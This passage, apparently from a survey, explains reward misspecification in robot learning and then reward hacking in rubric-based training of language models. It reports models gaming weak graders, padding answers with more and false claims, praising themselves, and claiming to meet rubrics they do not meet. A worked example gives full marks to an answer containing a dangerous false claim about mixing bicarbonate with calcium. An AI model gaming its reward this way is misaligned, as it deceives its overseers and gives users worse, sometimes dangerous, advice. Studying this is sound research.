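Φ lists the feature totals along a path, and α sets the size of the update.

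*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows what happens when a robot's only reward feature is a cup's distance from the table. When a person turns the cup upright so that it won't spill, the cup also moves a little up or down, so the robot changes its weight on height. After several such corrections the arm's path begins to oscillate, because the robot keeps adjusting that weight in response to corrections that weren't about height.

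Bobu and colleagues' remedy uses the number β to measure how closely a person's behaviour follows a given reward, whereas in inverse reward design β measured how well a designer chooses proxies. A trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(β w · Φ), with w scaled to length 1, so at β = 0 the person seems to act at random. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate it together with the weights w. If the estimated β is low for every possible w, no reward the robot can represent explains what the person did.

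In the coffee example, the maximum-entropy weight combines β and w in one number. A weight of zero therefore means that β is zero, so the demonstrator appears to choose at random with respect to the laptop.

During a correction the robot has to estimate β almost at once, so it compares the person's push with the weakest push that would have changed the features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

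Here u is the actual push, u\* is the weakest push that would have been enough, k is the number of joints the push can act on, and λ is the weight on the person's effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1, and a push of strength 3 would have been enough. If the person pushes with a strength of 3.1, β̂ is 5.7. If they push with a strength of 5, β̂ is 0.22, because most of the push must have served some other purpose. The less likely it is that the robot's features explain the push, the more the robot shrinks its update.

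Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, a distance that no feature measured, the robot's belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

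They also ran a study in which 12 people corrected the arm as it moved. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β significantly reduced its regret compared with the fixed rule. When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Estimating β helps only by making the robot learn less from corrections its features can't explain, so the robot still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright.

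### How a correlated feature hides the fault

Detection can fail because it depends on the input looking strange. Bobu and colleagues repeated the demonstrations of keeping the cup away from the body, with the person in a different position. Some demonstrators' paths now also stayed well clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred from such a path, with high confidence, that the demonstrator wanted to protect the laptop.

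In the coffee example, suppose the laptop is on the person's lap, so the only routes pass both or neither. If the demonstrator avoids them nine times out of ten, the robot gives the laptop a weight of −2.2, and so confidently but wrongly attributes the avoidance to the laptop. This error does no harm in that room, but in another room, where one route passes the laptop and the other passes the person, the robot will pass the person nine times out of ten.

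More varied demonstrations help. Some participants took a short path close to the laptop, and those demonstrations gave low confidence. With all 12 combined, overall confidence stayed low, although the laptop explanation still scored slightly higher than the alternatives.

The method can also make the opposite mistake and treat a demonstration as poorly explained when the robot has the right feature. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the best path dropped straight to the tabletop and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which feels more natural, so a single demonstration of this kind looked poorly explained. The method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people move. Bobu and colleagues regard failing to notice a missing feature as the more basic limitation. They expect it to get worse as the robot can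 represent more rewards, because some reward will then fit almost any single demonstration.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) propose that when a robot detects a missing feature, it should ask a person about that feature directly, rather than ask for more demonstrations of the whole task and learn a reward from the raw state. The person gives the robot "feature traces", movements that start where the feature is strongest and end where it is absent. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

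When a person corrects the robot, the robot estimates β. If β is above a threshold, it updates its weights as usual. Otherwise it asks for several traces, trains a small neural network φ on them, and adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero. It can then explain the original correction, so it uses that correction to update the weights and plan a new path.

A trace contains more information than it might seem to, because every earlier state on it should have a higher feature value than every later one. The network learns from these pairs using

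P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

which allows for some unsteadiness in the person's movement. Traces averaged 39 states, and a trace of that length gives 741 ordered pairs. The method also treats the starting points of different traces as equal in value, and likewise the end points. Ten traces of average length therefore provide 7,500 comparisons.

Bobu and colleagues taught a robot arm six features, including keeping a cup upright and keeping a polite distance from a person, with more space in front than at the side. They compared each learned feature with the intended one at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. Errors fell with more traces. The hardest feature, which penalised passing between two objects, was still only roughly right after ten traces.

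They then compared the method with maximum-entropy learning from full demonstrations, using a neural network over 27 numbers describing the positions of the robot's joints and the objects. Both methods had the same known features, which left out one relevant feature. The rewards learned with feature traces were closer to the true reward on all three tasks with any amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more states than the traces. These rewards also led to better paths.

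Twelve people who did not know the method later taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were far better than untrained ones and did not differ statistically significantly from the researchers' own. But the researchers had told them which features to teach, whereas someone who intervenes because a robot makes them uneasy may not know which feature is missing, or how to move the robot's arm from a position they find more comfortable to one they find less comfortable. Nearly all the participants were men with a technical background, and Bobu and colleagues caution against generalising from them.

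The experiments also had the opposite problem. The network had trouble learning from positions and orientations together because it found accidental correlations among them. The researchers therefore had to choose its inputs for each feature, giving it only positions or only orientations.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Giving the learner every feature and letting it find out which ones matter can fail when a reward is learned from comparisons. Tien, He and colleagues tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using simulated tasks with known true rewards so that a program could label the better of two trajectories. Each reward model, a small neural network, learned from 52,326 comparisons. The researchers then trained an agent on the learned reward and scored the agent by the true reward.

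| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The agents performed poorly even though they had succeeded in maximising the learned reward. In feeding, the agent trained on the learned reward averaged 277 on it, against 124 for the much better agent trained on the true reward. The worse agent also scored higher on the learned reward in the other two tasks.

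The reaching task shows how an accurate reward can do this. The true reward depends only on the arm's distance from the target and how much force it uses. The reward model also received joint angles, angular velocities and the target's coordinates, which Tien and colleagues call distractors because the true reward does not depend on them. In the training data, fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight, and the trained arm folded itself up and spun.

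Suppose the model gives speed a weight of 0.1, and speeds in the training data range from 0 to 3. Speed then changes a score by at most 0.3, which rarely reverses a comparison between trajectories whose scores differ by several points. Test comparisons come from the same kind of data, so accuracy on them stays high. But training the agent on this reward moves it toward whatever behavior scores highest, even if that behavior is far outside the data. An agent that spins at a speed of 200 gets 20 points for its speed.

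When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors from the reaching task, performance improved drastically, and it fell almost in proportion to the number they left in. Removing distractors did not help with feeding, where the model learned the wrong relationship between a relevant feature and the reward. That feature was the signed difference in position between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly all the training data, the spoon was in front of the face, where moving it in one direction always brings it closer to the mouth. The learned reward continued to favour that direction even when the spoon had passed the mouth and gone behind the patient's head. Removing irrelevant features is therefore only a partial remedy, because the training data must also show what happens when the spoon moves past the mouth.

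Accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing between reward models. When the simulated person sometimes made mistakes, some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for leaving the region covered by the training data, but the agent did even worse because it learned to exploit the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues later had more success with similar penalties, so the problem may have been how this one was built.

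These are small simulations with artificial comparisons, and the problem does not always occur. With enough data, the learned reward was roughly right for a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed.

### Hidden features and larger models

Tien and colleagues also removed relevant features. In one version of the feeding task, the reward model's inputs described only the spoon, the arm and the patient, not the food. The agent trained on that reward succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the inputs included everything relevant. It spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the patient's mouth.

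An agent that also couldn't observe the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time. It can feed someone without watching each piece of food, because holding the spoon level is enough. But the reward has to include information about the food, because it is the only signal that distinguishes a steady arm from a careless one.

Without the food feature, the model gave more weight to distance from the mouth, and to a joint angle and two components of the arm's movement that did not affect the true reward. Bobu and colleagues found the same substitution with corrections. A missing feature makes distractors more dangerous because the learner uses them to account for what the missing feature would have explained.

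Larger reward models did not solve the problem. Performance improved steadily with model size only on the feeding task with the largest dataset, and larger models did worse when there was little data. Tien and colleagues compared two model sizes by measuring each learned reward's distance from the true reward, where zero means the two are equivalent. The extra capacity helped the larger model match the true reward on the training data, where its distance was 0.21 against 0.23 for the smaller model. It hurt on the states that agents visited after training, where the larger model's distance was 0.71 against 0.60.

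However, adding a well-chosen feature can help a great deal. The reward for scratching an itch depends on touching the right place, moving far enough since the last contact and not pressing too hard. The model had all the measurements needed to learn this but never did, even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a feature for whether the robot had just completed a scratch. The model had failed to combine the measurements itself, so someone who understood the task had to combine them.

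### Using a language model to mark what is irrelevant

People usually know which features are distractors, and they can often say so. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The state consists of 19 numbers that give the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the locations of the table, the laptop and a person. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the state, then marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.

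The simplest use of these marks is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but a single wrong mark then deletes something important. Hwang and colleagues instead add a penalty during training:

Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j disturbed) − r(s)|

The mark mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 otherwise. The penalty is high if the learned reward changes when random noise disturbs a number marked 0. The penalty only discourages the reward from depending on that number, so strong evidence from the demonstrations can still override an incorrect mark.

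In simulation, the learned rewards were used to predict which of two paths a user would prefer. The method did up to 15% better than an earlier one that used the instruction only as an extra input, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data. On a real robot, with demonstrations from two experts, the best path under the learned reward had 45% lower regret, or 59% lower if the marks were perfect.

Instructions can be ambiguous too. If somebody says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points to infer what the person was avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76% of the time. After this step, about 71% of the numbers marked relevant were relevant, up from 53%, but about 12% of the relevant numbers were still missed. Missing a relevant number is worse than marking an irrelevant one as relevant, which leaves the learner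 no worse off than before. When a relevant number is marked irrelevant, training pushes the reward towards ignoring it, which is how an omitted feature arises. The marks came from GPT-4o and the clarifications from GPT-5, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Asking about what the teaching missed

A language model can judge what usually matters in a task, but not how well a particular person has taught it. Somebody who demonstrates how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay little attention to the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature its own β:

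P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

where each φ is that feature's total along the trajectory. Only the products of β and w affect the probability. If the product for the laptop is zero, the person may not care about the laptop or may not have been attending to it, and the demonstrations cannot reveal which.

Demonstrations can reveal which features people neglected, because those features vary more across demonstrations than the ones people control carefully. What counts as wide variation depends on the feature, so Merker and colleagues first simulate policies that do and do not optimise it, then compare the variance in the demonstrations with the variance in each group. The robot then names the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and with a real arm, these targeted requests led to better learned rewards than random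 requests or collecting more data. Variance is a weaker signal for a feature that hardly changes in the training environment, because it will be low whether or not anybody attended to the feature.

Giving new demonstrations means retrying something people have already found hard. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, proposes an easier method in which the robot shows two paths and the person picks one. The robot first sorts its features into three groups. For well-taught features, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations. For underspecified features, it discards what it learned and starts over with no assumption about their weights. A language model identifies the irrelevant features, and the robot assumes their weights are close to zero.

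The robot then chooses the question it expects to be most informative. Its uncertainty is now mostly about the underspecified features, so it tends to choose pairs of paths that differ in those. Without the sorting, it would use its first questions to correct false conclusions from the demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated tasks. In Stove, an arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. Four features matter, including whether the utensil points at the person, and four are distractors, such as distance from a banana. In Coffee, the arm carries a cup past a laptop and a person. It should keep the cup upright and near the table, and ignore an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. Simulated teachers neglected either one or two of the relevant features, which gave 20 cases in all.

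On average, the learned rewards selected paths that scored 13.0% higher than those from standard question selection after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in Stove, when the teacher had neglected both the distance from the person and the direction of the utensil. Treating irrelevant features as irrelevant accounted for only part of the improvement. Much of it seems to have come from discarding what the robot had wrongly learned about the neglected features from the demonstrations. If a well-taught feature is wrongly diagnosed as neglected, the robot discards good information about it and has to learn it again.

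In a study of the Coffee task with 12 people, the researchers varied whether the robot sorted its features and whether it told people which feature to focus on. After ten questions, each change had significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped by more than the sum of their separate effects. Telling people what to focus on also made the questions easier and reduced their reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But answers about one feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others, so in simulations where the teacher had neglected only one feature, performance peaked early and then declined. One participant likewise wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

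The study did not test the hardest step, sorting the features, because the robot received the correct sorting. Participants also knew the four objectives in advance, and a simulated teacher supplied the flawed demonstrations. The study therefore supports the questioning method more than the diagnosis behind the questions.

### Features that are not on the list

These recent methods choose among features already supplied to them. Merker and colleagues assume a list of candidates, with eight entries in each simulated task, and Masked IRL assumes a state description of 19 numbers. If a phone lies on the table and neither the list nor the state description includes it, the language model cannot mark it as relevant, the robot cannot measure the variance in its distance, and no question will be about it. Feature traces can add a feature that nobody listed, but only if the network can compute it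 from the raw state, whose 27 positions do not include the coffee's temperature.

A reward can also include a relevant feature but define it badly. Merker and colleagues tested their learned rewards on a real robot arm that carried a knife through a kitchen, past a stove and a stand-in for a cat. The stove feature measured the distance from the hand to the centre of the cooktop. Because the stove is large, the arm could pass close to its edge while the measured distance still seemed safe. No answer about that feature would have corrected this.

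Listing more candidate features makes such gaps less likely, but it brings back the distractors and makes the diagnosis harder. The variance method considers every possible set of neglected features, which means 256 sets for eight candidates and about a billion for thirty. Merker and colleagues therefore have a language model shorten the list first, but the robot will not ask about any feature the model removes by mistake.

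## How do language models exploit rubrics that check only some properties?

A robot's designer can usually measure something relevant to the task, such as a distance or a speed, but no instrument measures whether a long answer to a medical question is good. Such questions also often have no single correct answer that a program could check. Developers therefore list the properties a good answer should have and ask another language model to check for them. An answer can have every listed property and still contain errors that the list doesn't cover.

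### A rubric is a feature map

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a form of this training that much later work builds on. For each prompt, a language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, with a reference answer as a guide. A second model, the grader, then decides whether a response meets each criterion. Let cⱼ(x, y) be 1 if response y to prompt x meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and let wⱼ be the weight of that criterion. The reward is

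r(x, y) = (w₁c₁(x, y) + … + wₖcₖ(x, y)) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

A rubric reward is Abbeel and Ng's linear reward with yes-or-no features. The feature map turns a response into a list of k zeros and ones, and dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Unlike a robot's reward, it has different features for each prompt, and a grader decides the value of each feature, so the feature map consists of the criteria and the grader together. Responses with the same list get the same reward, and a rubric with seven criteria allows only 128 different lists.

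During training, the model writes several responses to each prompt (16 in these experiments), and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They gave pitfall criteria, which award credit for avoiding a particular error, a weight of 0.9.

The method worked well by the measures they used. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared it with one whose grader simply rated each response from 1 to 10. In the best rubric-trained version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up separate verdicts. That version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test.

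The HealthBench score was 37.2% both with and without the pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write because the writer has to anticipate which errors a model will make.

### A short answer and a padded one

In one of their examples, a 65 kg patient has dangerously acidic blood, with a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Four of the criteria, slightly shortened, make a small rubric.

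| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that a partial dose avoids overcorrection | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The short answer gives the calculation and the dose, and earns 2.0 out of 3.0. The padded answer also covers the two points the short answer missed, then claims that the bicarbonate can safely share a drip line with calcium. That claim is false and dangerous, because the two react to form solid particles. No criterion mentions calcium, so the padded answer gets full marks.

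The false claim changes none of the four features, so reweighting them would not help. The reward favours adding material, whether true or false, and a model that makes more claims will usually make more false ones.

The grader can also make mistakes. Suppose the short answer had called 150 mEq "a cautious dose". A careless grader might accept this as an explanation of the danger of overcorrection, which would raise the reward to 0.90. The rubric would contain the right criterion, but the grader would have misapplied it. A better grader would avoid this error but would still give the padded answer full marks.

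### Credit for criteria that an answer does not meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied these two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,800 science prompts, each prompt with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers on the same rubrics, so any difference between the panel's scores and the training grader's comes from the grading alone. Training never used the panel's scores.

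They measured how much of what the model had just learned was spurious. Every 25 training steps, they calculated

exploitation rate = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N

where the sums cover every criterion for 300 test prompts. N is 1 if the training grader credits a criterion that it did not credit 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject that criterion. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a weight of 13, the rate is 65%.

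| Domain | Training grader | Agreement with panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | Strong | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rate of 65% covers only new credits, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the model's score is false. Some wrong credits would appear even without any learning, because a grader's verdicts on similar answers vary by chance. A rise in the rate during training is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the rate at any one time.

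Other measurements support this reading. The panel's score for the model trained with the weak medical grader rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the training grader's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the same model improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

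The results for the strong grader are harder to interpret, because it may have been right to give some of the credit that the panel rejected. It agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did when Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong grader 80, and the weak grader 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

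### How graders go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and sort 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and found three types of failure. The examples below illustrate these types with the bicarbonate rubric.

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | It states the formula but never applies it to this patient |
| The grader infers something the answer never states | 34.6% | It recommends "a cautious dose", and the grader counts this as explaining the risk of overcorrection |
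| The grader accepts something related or too general | 29.4% | It advises giving bicarbonate slowly, and the grader counts this as recommending 150 mEq over four hours |

In each case, the grader's verdict depends on a coarser feature than the one the criterion describes. For example, the grader may accept A alone when the criterion requires both A and B. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

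Criteria with several parts are common. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a language model checked the rubrics of HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, and flagged 29.6% of the criteria as combining several requirements.

A model can also earn credit by claiming to satisfy the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that made such claims increasingly often, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight of its responses got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score could no longer distinguish between those responses.

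Some graders barely respond to the wording of a criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria without changing the answers. The grader reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because some verdicts should stay the same. For instance, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both a criterion that requires it to recommend seeing a doctor and one that requires it to advise against seeing a doctor.

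Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the criteria. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the weak graders, the training score was still rising at the end of the run, so it couldn't be used to detect that peak.

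The same test shows that the criteria were within the model's ability. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 from the panel when its prompt included the medical rubrics. That is about twice the best score that training with the weak grader achieved without the rubrics in the prompt.

### Which grader errors does a model find?

An ordinary grader has many biases, and nobody knows the true quality of the answers it grades. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both problems by planting a known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, one grader applies the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer has a trait the researchers chose. The model trains on the sum of the two scores, while the researchers track the rubric score separately.

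Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each of four habits: using particular words, blessing the reader, praising its own answer, and using a particular layout. They tested each habit on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset for following instructions. In six of the eight runs, the model exploited the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. The other two runs, blessings on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench, did not lead to hacking, perhaps because the model rarely produced those habits there.

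The researchers dated the start of hacking by a gap between the total and the rubric score and by the spread of the habit among high-scoring answers. They compared this date with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The ratio is the odds that a good answer shows the habit, divided by the odds that a poor answer does.

| Training data | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
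|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the model found a habit sooner if good answers were more likely to show it. A likely reason is that training on the rubric already encourages whatever accompanies good answers, and this works against habits of poor answers. But there were only six runs, and the early habits have ratios close to 1, so the pattern depends heavily on self-praise.

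Habits usually spread quickly once the model had found them, but the layout was an exception. On VerInstruct, it took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked the untrained model for each habit directly, it produced the layout in only 66% of attempts, against at least 95% for the others. An exploit therefore requires a model able to produce the behavior, as well as a flaw in the grader.

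The hacking also hurt the model's performance. Training without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The two other HealthBench runs with hacking ended between 43 and 45, a smaller improvement than in the run without a planted bias.

CHERRL provides better evidence of cause than Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of graders because only the bonus differs between runs. But its biases are cruder than most real ones. The bonus is large, given that the researchers count any rubric score above 0.5 as success, and they trained only one small model.

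### When the rubric omits what matters

Even a perfect grader can only apply the criteria in its rubric. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) points out that the usual rubric reward measures coverage, so redundant or false content doesn't lower the reward unless a criterion checks for it.

To test how much this matters, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the medical model they had trained with the strong grader. The three panel models judged each pair of answers once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On 432 prompts, neither comparison was a tie, and on 304 of those, a majority of the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

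Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall.

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

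All three judges independently rated the trained model lower overall. In the other runs, judges without a rubric also preferred the original model. The decline was smallest in the science run with the strong grader, where the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons.

The judges without a rubric still had a prompt that listed the five dimensions and instructed them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. With other instructions, they might have penalized the extra length less, but the drop in factual correctness would be a concern under almost any instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts only on whether answers meet criteria, not on these overall preferences.

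### Things to include and things to avoid

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what the grader has to check. Criteria about things to include had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about things to avoid had 8.6%.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
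| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All things to include** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Contains no factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All things to avoid** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

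Most rubrics consist mainly of things an answer should include, because nobody can list every way an answer might be wrong, misleading or bloated. A model can therefore raise its score by including more of those things.

Safety disclaimers are an example of a stand-in feature. The share of disclaimer criteria that the model satisfied more than doubled, but its safety rating fell slightly. A model can tell users to see a doctor in every answer without making the rest of the answer any safer.

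The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and the number of wrong claims rose too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. As the model satisfied more criteria about things to include, its answers became longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more claims (0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of these criteria satisfied (−0.01). Most of the additional errors therefore seem to come from making more claims rather than less reliable ones.

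These correlations fit the explanation but do not establish it. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the cause directly by training a model on rubrics that give more weight to things to avoid. They also trained only once in each setting, so some of the differences between runs could be due to chance.

On HealthBench prompts, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder results to HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid. But the judges who rated the answers did not see the rubrics, and the model had not trained on them. A more likely reason is that the model's answers to these prompts grew by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 2.8 on the original prompts.

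### The same reversal, with a different explanation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal across three training runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then tested it on HealthBench's ordinary criteria and on physician-written criteria not used in training. The average score on the ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

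The researchers also measured the incentive directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Neither the needless test nor the deleted advice had a noticeable effect, since a harmless paraphrase also moved the reward by about a point.

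They blame the weighted sum, disputing Mahmoud and colleagues' view that missing criteria are the main cause. A model that gets the crucial decision wrong can make up the lost points by meeting several easy criteria. When they kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit only for complete groups of criteria, the model recovered about a third of the loss. Each such group is a new feature built from old ones, like the combined condition that would have stopped the Lego arm from flipping its brick. Missing criteria may also contribute, since about two-thirds of the loss remained.

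The reversal does not occur everywhere. In creative and other writing tasks, two language models that judged without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the original model in 1.2% of pairs and the other preferred it in 90.3%, so each judge alone would have supported a confident but opposite conclusion. This disagreement is a reason for caution about all results that rely on language models as judges, including those of Mahmoud and colleagues, although their three judges agreed.

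### Damaging an answer to see whether its score falls

To look for missing features without training a model, researchers can damage an answer in a known way and grade it again. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this in *RubricRobustness* on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They reversed the meaning of some sentences, deleted others, or added irrelevant text.

Reversed sentences lowered the scores sharply, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench as the share of reversed sentences increased. Irrelevant text had much less effect. The score often fell by a quarter only after more than 35% of the sentences had been altered. Training a model on such scores would therefore do little to discourage padding.

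A single serious error is harder to detect than many reversed sentences. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took a set of answers and planted one clinical error in each, leaving the rest unchanged. The errors included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they said the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

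When an original answer and a damaged version of it were scored on three medical benchmarks, the most common result on each was a tie. In one case, a dose a hundred times too high left the score unchanged. With ties counted as half a success, the original answer beat the damaged one 59.9% of the time on HealthBench, compared with 50% for guessing. Results on HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question, were close to guessing.

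Wrong verdicts cannot explain all of this, because ties remained the most common result on HealthBench with two other graders. The features that the rubrics check matter more. Rubrics often caught advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care, since rubric writers can anticipate that mistake, but they usually missed wrong doses and thresholds. When Farrow and colleagues removed all criteria about specific facts from another set of rubrics, the share of ties on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%.

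The experiment shows that a model's reward would often stay the same if it started making these errors. The errors are artificial, and the experiment does not show how often models make them.

### Criteria that reward an error

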